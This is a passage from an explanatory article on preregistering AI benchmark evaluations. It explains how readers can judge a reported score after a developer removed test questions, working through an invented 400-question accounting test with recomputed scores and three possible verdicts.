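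*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers whole evaluation projects, from setting goals to reporting. The protocol is mainly for small and medium-sized teams without established procedures. Evaluators register after writing the project plan, and can return to earlier stages if they document and justify the change. This is more flexible than a strict confirmatory test, and probably more realistic for a company deciding whether a chatbot is good enough for its customers. But a team that keeps revising its goals after seeing scores is doing exploratory work, even if it documents the changes well.

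Government guidance is more general. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to testing language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and presents its advice as preliminary and voluntary. According to a fundraising page on the crowdfunding site Manifund, the draft compares setting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

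The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, goes further in its *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations, but only in the list of terms at the end, not among the numbered steps. It recommends that evaluators write, review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they get access to the model. Drafting the report first is useful because evaluators have to leave a space for every result they plan to give. The guidance also recommends version numbers and a record of each change, with the reason for it and its effect on the results.

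### Waiting for a model that does not exist yet

Most of these proposals rely on evaluators not running the test before they register, which nobody can check if the model is already available. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, avoid this problem by testing the claim on a future model. ("P-hacking" means changing an analysis until the result is statistically significant.) A researcher uses current models to settle the prompts and analysis, registers them with a definition of which future models are eligible, and runs the registered analysis on the first eligible model released.

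Thomas and colleagues tested the design on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, language models judged whether AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, the models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories, which was the second day about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether the same combination also worked on the next model.

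| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Failures expected if hacks had no lasting effect | 88% | 75% |

The last row is a calculation from their published results. In the diary task, 44 of the 173 usable results that had a successor, or 25%, reached the 53% bar. If reaching it were only luck each time, about 75% of the hacks would fail on the next model, and 73% did. With 100 diaries, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Statistical significance requires 59%, which only two of the 44 hacks reached. So the diary task shows that lucky results tend not to repeat, which a fresh set of diaries could also have shown. It provides little evidence on whether prompts that really mislead one model will mislead the next.

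The peer reviews are more informative, and they are less encouraging because some ways of misleading a model evidently still work on a new one. Only 12% of all results reached the 3% bar, but 26% of the hacks carried over, about twice the rate expected by chance. For example, asking for verdicts on ten reviews at a time produced enough false accusations to reach the bar on three successive models from two companies.

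Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model, one worked on Grok. This fits the earlier results, but seven cases are too few to add much evidence, and six of them came from the diary task.

The design adds little delay when several companies' models are eligible. For someone registering on a random day in the study period, the median wait was 10.3 days. The design suits claims about language models in general, or about a benchmark. A benchmark's makers could freeze its questions, grader and weights, then see whether their findings hold for the next few releases. The design can't test whether one existing model is better than another. It also doesn't protect against a developer that makes the next model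 itself, since its staff can run the test on that model before the public knows it exists.

### How often evaluators preregister

The records that Reuel and colleagues compiled have a field for a preregistration link, which is filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. This is weak evidence that nobody preregisters, because the records draw on existing databases of benchmark descriptions and test results, whose fields don't appear to include preregistration. Reuel and colleagues also deliberately leave decisions made before a test to separate registries. In addition, evaluators register a particular evaluation, while the field belongs to a benchmark that hundreds of evaluators may use. Even if a plan exists, readers can't find it through these records.

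The Manifund page gives another count. Its author read all 29 case studies that Singapore's AI assurance programme had published in 2025 and 2026, and could work out the pass/fail rule in only three, although the programme asks participants to publish their thresholds. The author is raising money for a registration tool and so has an interest in finding a gap. The page also reports an objection from an assurance firm, which said its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing begins. Such plans may be common, but outsiders can't use them to check a published score if they are private.

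### Where preregistration fails

Preregistration has a longer history in psychology, where vague plans are a common problem. Bakker's team scored registered plans on how well they ruled out 29 choices that researchers might make after seeing the data. On a scale from 0 to 3, the median was 0.57 for plans written on an open-ended form and 0.81 for those on a structured form with detailed instructions. The best plan scored 1.47. The scoring was strict, since a 3 required researchers to rule out departures explicitly, but some plans were so unclear that the team had trouble counting the hypotheses. An AI developer that registers only that it "will remove faulty questions" has made the same mistake, because it can still decide what counts as faulty after seeing the results.

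Researchers also depart from their plans without telling readers. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had no departures. Among the other 25, researchers disclosed every departure in one study and none in nine. A departure can improve a study, but readers can't judge one they don't know about, and few will compare the article with the plan line by line.

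Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies in psychology report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Registration would produce this difference if it reduced selective reporting. But the difference could also arise partly because more careful researchers are more likely to register, so it doesn't show how much registration itself reduces selective reporting.

Pilot runs are a harder problem for AI than for psychology. A psychologist who secretly runs a study before registering it has to recruit and pay participants twice. An AI developer can run the whole test overnight, register the settings that worked and run it again the next day. The second result will look like a successful prediction. Asking for a history of pilot runs helps with honest developers, who may not realise how much that history matters, but dishonest ones can leave runs out.

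Developers also control access to their unreleased models and sometimes, as with FrontierMath, to some of the questions. An outside evaluator can register a plan in good faith without knowing how often the developer has already tried the same test, or whether the developer supplied the version that scored highest.

Finally, a developer can follow a plan perfectly and still learn nothing if the test is bad. Registering a wrong answer key doesn't make it right, and registering a CFI cutoff of 0.95 doesn't make it suitable for a set of highly correlated benchmarks. Rigid plans can also preserve mistakes. One of Hofman and colleagues' students came to think a different way of filling in missing survey answers was better, but kept the registered one because of the protocol. Reporting results from both methods would have been more useful.

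### Other ways to limit the search

Holding back some items protects against overfitting even without a preregistered plan. The International Network's guidance recommends three separate sets: two to five items for a first look, 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Scoring on fewer items makes the result less precise. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points on the full test but 4.1 on a quarter of it. The network describes its recommended percentages as a rule of thumb, and a developer with only a few hundred items would often do better to tune on fewer of them.

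Held-out items lose their value as developers reuse them. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" that slows this loss. The developer never sees the held-out items and instead sends each question, such as how accurate a model is with a certain prompt, to a program. The program calculates the answer on both the tuning set and the held-out set. If the two answers are close, it returns only the tuning result. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added.

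For example, with a threshold of about 3 points, if a prompt scores 78% on the tuning set and 77% on the held-out set, the program reports 78%, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the held-out items. If the held-out score is 71%, the program reports roughly 71%, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores. This allows many more queries than an ordinary held-out set can safely support, but it needs a lot of items. With 100 items, the standard error at 70% accuracy is 4.6 points, so the two scores would often differ by more than the threshold by chance alone. The method also doesn't stop an evaluator from changing the weights or the reported subset after the scores come back.

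A hashed commitment can show that a plan existed by a certain time without revealing any test questions. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically recover the file from the hash. A developer can publish the hash of its plan with a time stamp from an independent service. When it later releases the file, anyone can check that the file matches the hash. The tool described on the Manifund page does this for a plan with nine fields, including the threshold, the measure and the dataset.

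The time stamp proves that the file existed on a certain date. The tool's author says that the tool proves only that the developer set the bar first, but even this is slightly too strong, because the developer could already have run the test. The author admits that the tool can't yet link a plan to the run that tested it. A developer could also hash many plans and reveal the one that turned out best. Covering every combination of the seven two-way choices described earlier would take only 128 files. A public registry would help with this if it showed every commitment a developer had made and required the developer to open them all.

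Outside evaluators can keep both the items and the scoring away from the developer, which makes it much harder to tune a model to the test. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, in what MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* calls a sequestered environment. Defense One (2026) reports that the first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and that participation is voluntary. A developer that expects a poor result can therefore stay away. An outside evaluator may also revise its test after seeing scores, as Artificial Analysis did in September, so independent evaluators have as much reason as developers to register their plans.

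An evaluator who can't justify one set of choices over another can report the results under all of them. Vaccaro did this for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and analysis rules, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented the effect as robust.

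Thomas and colleagues consider such robustness checks an inadequate safeguard against p-hacking. They have a point, because somebody still decides which combinations are reasonable, and a developer could fill the list with variations that favour its model. Vaccaro's answer is to register both the list and the rule for combining the results before running any of the variations. For the comparison of A and B, the developer might list three prompts, two graders and two ways of treating refusals, which makes 12 results. If A leads in all 12, its lead doesn't depend on those choices. If it leads in seven, readers will see that the developer could easily have reported either answer.

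## How to judge a report whose test suite changed

Most readers of an AI evaluation can't rerun the test or question the people who changed it, but they do have the report and public records, such as old versions of the test, dated announcements and other models' results. A reader who makes seven checks in order can often work out from these sources how much evidence a revised score provides.

In an invented report, a developer claims that its model can correctly answer at least 80% of a 400-question accounting test. On the first run, the model answers 312 correctly, or 78%. The developer then removes 40 questions that it calls faulty, including 32 that the model got wrong, and reports a new score of 304 out of 360, or 84.4%.

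### 1. Find the earlier version

The version that produced the first score may still be in the test's public code repository, an archived web page or an earlier paper. Some maintainers make it easy to find. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a test of AI agents that operate a computer. When its maintainers correct a mistake, they publish a new release and leave the old one unedited. They say that people should compare scores only within one release.

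If the old version is gone, the reader can still use the number of removed questions to work out the range of possible first scores. Suppose the reader knows only that the developer removed 40 questions and that the model answered 304 of the other 360 correctly. If the model got all 40 wrong, its first score was 304 out of 400, or 76%. If it got all 40 right, its first score was 344, or 86%. The threshold lies inside this range, so the reader can't tell whether the claim depended on the removals. If the developer had removed only five questions, the range would be 83.3% to 84.7%, and the model would have met the threshold either way. If the report doesn't give the number of removed questions, the reader can't conclude anything about the first score.

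### 2. List every change

The reader should compare the two versions' questions, scoring rules and reported subsets directly, because a list of changes may be incomplete. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning in power-grid protection, gets a new version whenever there is a change to its labels, its metrics or the rule for which samples count. Under that policy, the accounting test would need a new version number after losing 40 questions.

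The size of a version change is a poor guide to whether scores are comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a version-numbering scheme from software, in which the first number marks major redesigns, the second additions or adjustments, and the third bug fixes. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes a similar scheme for a benchmark of text-embedding models. But fixing a bug in a grader can change every score. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, versions 1.3 and 1.4 only added models, while version 1.4.1 changed an answer key. Its maintainers state which versions have comparable scores.

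A test can also change while keeping the same name. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that OpenAI tested its o3 model on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols. OpenAI disclosed the change and said it made the test harder and more realistic, but o3's score can't be compared with results on the original.

Readers can use a complete list to draw conclusions about this test only, because the developer may have run other tests and left them out. Carro and colleagues note that recent reports from some of the largest developers contain very little about unreported benchmarks.

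### 3. Date each change against the first results

In the invented case, the developer published the 400 questions on 3 May, ran the model on 10 May and removed the 40 questions on 21 May. The results could therefore have influenced the removals, although the dates don't show that they did. If the developer had removed the questions on 5 May, the 10 May run could not have influenced the choice, but an earlier private run could have.

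This check needs the dates of both the evaluation and the change. *Frontier Lag* (2026) presents VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist that includes the exact model version and the evaluation date. The checklist's separate specification treats a missing date as grounds for rejecting a study, but the date isn't among the three items the paper names as grounds for outright rejection.

Even a fair review can depend on the results if the results prompted it. Suppose the developer reviewed its questions because the model scored 78%, but would have published a score of 82% without a review. The model then gets a second chance if it fails, but its score is never rechecked if it passes.

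### 4. Check the reasons without using the scores

If the developer had picked the 40 questions at random, about nine of them would have been failures:

40 × 88/400 = 8.8

The standard deviation is about 2.5, so chance can't explain 32 failures. But models fail faulty questions more often than sound ones, so the excess doesn't prove bias. If all 40 answer keys were wrong and the model matched a wrong key 20% of the time by accident, a fair review would remove, on average, 32 failures and 8 passes. A one-sided review of the model's failures could produce the same numbers.

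To tell these explanations apart, someone has to judge the questions without knowing how the model did on them. Some reasons are easy to check. *AusClinBench*, for example, changed its answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current clinical guideline, which anyone can look up. If the developer has published the 40 accounting questions, a reader who knows the subject can work through five chosen at random. If only 10 of the 40 removals were justified, the chance that all five sampled removals would be justified is less than 1 in 2,000. But a clean sample doesn't rule out a few unjustified removals. If there were four, a sample of five would include none of them 57% of the time.

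When the stated reason for changing a test suite is ambiguity, readers can also check whether human agreement changed. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) argues that a revision meant to reduce ambiguity should measurably change how often annotators agree. This should be measured with new annotators, because dropping the questions on which a group disagreed will always raise that group's agreement.

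Now suppose that independent reviewers who haven't seen any scores uphold only 10 of the removals, 8 failures and 2 passes. The model failed 80 of the 390 questions that the reviewers would keep, or about a fifth, so 30 of these chosen without regard to the results would include about six failures. The 30 removals that the reviewers rejected include 24 failures, and faulty questions can no longer explain the excess.

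This is strong evidence that the removals are linked to the model's failures, but not that anyone intended to cheat. The staff may have looked at failures first and been too quick to decide that the questions were faulty. Or the 30 questions may have been unusually hard, so that the staff found them confusing and the model got them wrong.

### 5. See whether the change reached every model

Other models' answers can help test whether the questions were hard. Suppose a second model answered 304 of the original 400 correctly. It failed 8 of the 10 questions the reviewers rejected, but only 6 of the other 30. It failed 23% of the questions the reviewers would keep, so we would expect it to fail about seven of those 30. The 30 questions were no harder than usual for this model, so difficulty is a less likely explanation than a search that began with the first model's failures.

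The reader should also check that the report scores both models on the same version of the test suite. The International Network advises using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, even when a test's purpose justifies different prompts. If the report compares the first model's revised score with the second model's original score, the comparison is invalid. Using the 360 questions for both models fixes this but doesn't make the choice of questions neutral.

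### 6. Recompute the scores under both versions

| Version | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 400 questions | 312 (78.0%) | 304 (76.0%) |
| Developer's revision, 360 questions | 304 (84.4%) | 278 (77.2%) |
| Upheld removals only, 390 questions | 310 (79.5%) | 302 (77.4%) |

The first model passes the threshold only on the developer's version, so the claim depends on the 30 removals that the reviewers rejected. It fails narrowly on the reviewed version. If the reviewers had upheld the removal of three more questions it failed, its score would have been 310 out of 387, or 80.1%. The first model's lead over the second is about 2 points on the original and reviewed versions, but 7 on the developer's.

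Outsiders can make this table only if they have each model's result on each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish such records, and describes an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 questions. Stored answers also let evaluators correct a question without rerunning the models. *AusClinBench*'s maintainers rescored their rheumatic fever question from saved replies, so random variation in a new run couldn't affect the change in scores.

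Rescoring old answers may not be possible for tests of AI agents, because the software around the test has changed too. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running a few "anchor" systems under both versions of the test, on paired tasks where possible. Without these anchors, the reader should treat results from the two versions as separate comparisons.

The judgment also depends on whether the claim is about this test or about accounting questions in general. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analysis methods can confuse different notions of performance. The model scored below 80% on the 390 reviewed questions. For similar questions in general, the 95% confidence interval runs from 75.2% to 83.2%, so the result neither establishes the claim nor rules it out.

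ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, recommends giving such intervals for almost all evaluations. But an interval doesn't correct for selective removal. The developer's 84.4% has an interval from 80.3% to 87.8%, entirely above the threshold, calculated on the assumption that nobody chose the questions by looking at the answers.

### 7. Look for results on new questions or later models

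New questions can confirm the claim if there are enough of them, they cover the same material, and nobody used the model's results to choose them. If the model's true accuracy is 84.4%, a test with 500 new questions has about a 70% chance of producing a 95% interval entirely above 80%. With 100 questions, the interval would usually include 80%, so the reader could draw no firm conclusion.

A later model's results can show that the revised test still ranks models sensibly, or that a pattern found with earlier models persists, but they can't show that the original model reached 80%.

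### What reporting standards make possible

Several recent standards and guides ask for some of the information these checks need. All are voluntary.

| Source | What it asks evaluators to record or report | Checks it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Number of questions used and in the original test, how they chose any subset, changes to an outside designer's scoring, handling of ambiguous questions, whether they set thresholds before the run | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
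| Reuel and colleagues | Policy for tracking versions, rules for revising questions after a pilot, dated departures from the plan, a way to publish corrections | 1, 2, 3 |
| *Frontier Lag* | Exact model version and evaluation date | 3 |
| International Network | Version labels, and the reason for each change during tuning and its effect | 1, 2, 4 |
| Carro and colleagues | A registered plan, and a final report that explains every departure from it | 2, 3 |

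McCaslin and colleagues come closest to requiring disclosure of excluded questions. Their standard covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and a report can get full credit on some criteria only by giving details of the exclusions. These details must be in the report itself, which helps a reader who has nothing else. But in one of their model answers, an invented developer says it threw out five questions on which experts disagreed, without saying whether the AI had passed them. A reader could do the range calculation in the first check but couldn't recompute the score. Staff in the same example also refined the grading rubric while reading responses, which could be a result-dependent revision.

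The International Network tells evaluators to keep full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final. If evaluators published the logs, outsiders could recompute the scores. Carro and colleagues allow the registered plan to stay private, but then only people with access can compare it with the final report.

Other guidance puts less emphasis on versions. ISED's minimum disclosures cover the purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest, but not a version history. *BetterBench*, an earlier framework by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, rates benchmarks on 46 criteria. The three maintenance criteria require recently checked code, a feedback channel and a contact person, so a benchmark can meet all three without keeping its old versions.

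Asking for information also doesn't guarantee that readers will get it. Reuel and colleagues compared existing records with their reporting scheme for *Evaluation Cards* and found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation in the scheme.

### Three verdicts

The verdict describes the evidence for the claim, not the developer's honesty. A claim is **confirmed on fresh or preregistered evidence** if the model meets the threshold on suitable new questions, or under a plan and revision rules that the developer registered before the first run. Suppose the model later answers 422 of 500 new questions correctly. A reader could then write:

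> The model answered 84.4% of 500 new questions correctly (95% interval 81.0% to 87.3%). This supports the claim that it can answer at least 80% of questions of this kind.

The evidence is **exploratory** if the reader can see what changed, but the changes may have depended on the results and nobody has tested the claim on new questions. This is the right verdict on the invented report:

> The model scored 78.0% on the original test. After seeing this result, the developer removed 40 questions and reported 84.4%. Independent reviewers upheld ten of the removals. Excluding only those ten questions gives a score of 79.5%, which does not support the claim of 80%.

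If the reviewers had upheld all 40 removals, 84.4% would be a reasonable estimate of the model's score on the sound questions. The evidence would still be exploratory, because the developer ordered the review only after the model had failed.

The claim is **not assessable from what is disclosed** if missing information prevents the reader from telling whether the revision decided the outcome:

The developer reports 84.4% on 360 questions after removing 40. It has not disclosed the original score or the removed questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model would have reached 80% without the removals.

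This wording doesn't accuse the developer of wrongdoing. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats a missing field as "a claim not made", not an error. Developers can have good reasons to keep test questions secret, since publishing them may help people misuse a model or let later models train on the answers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving hazardous details to an independent body and including its statement in the report. If that body checked the removed questions and recomputed the score, its statement could justify one of the other two verdicts while the questions stayed private.
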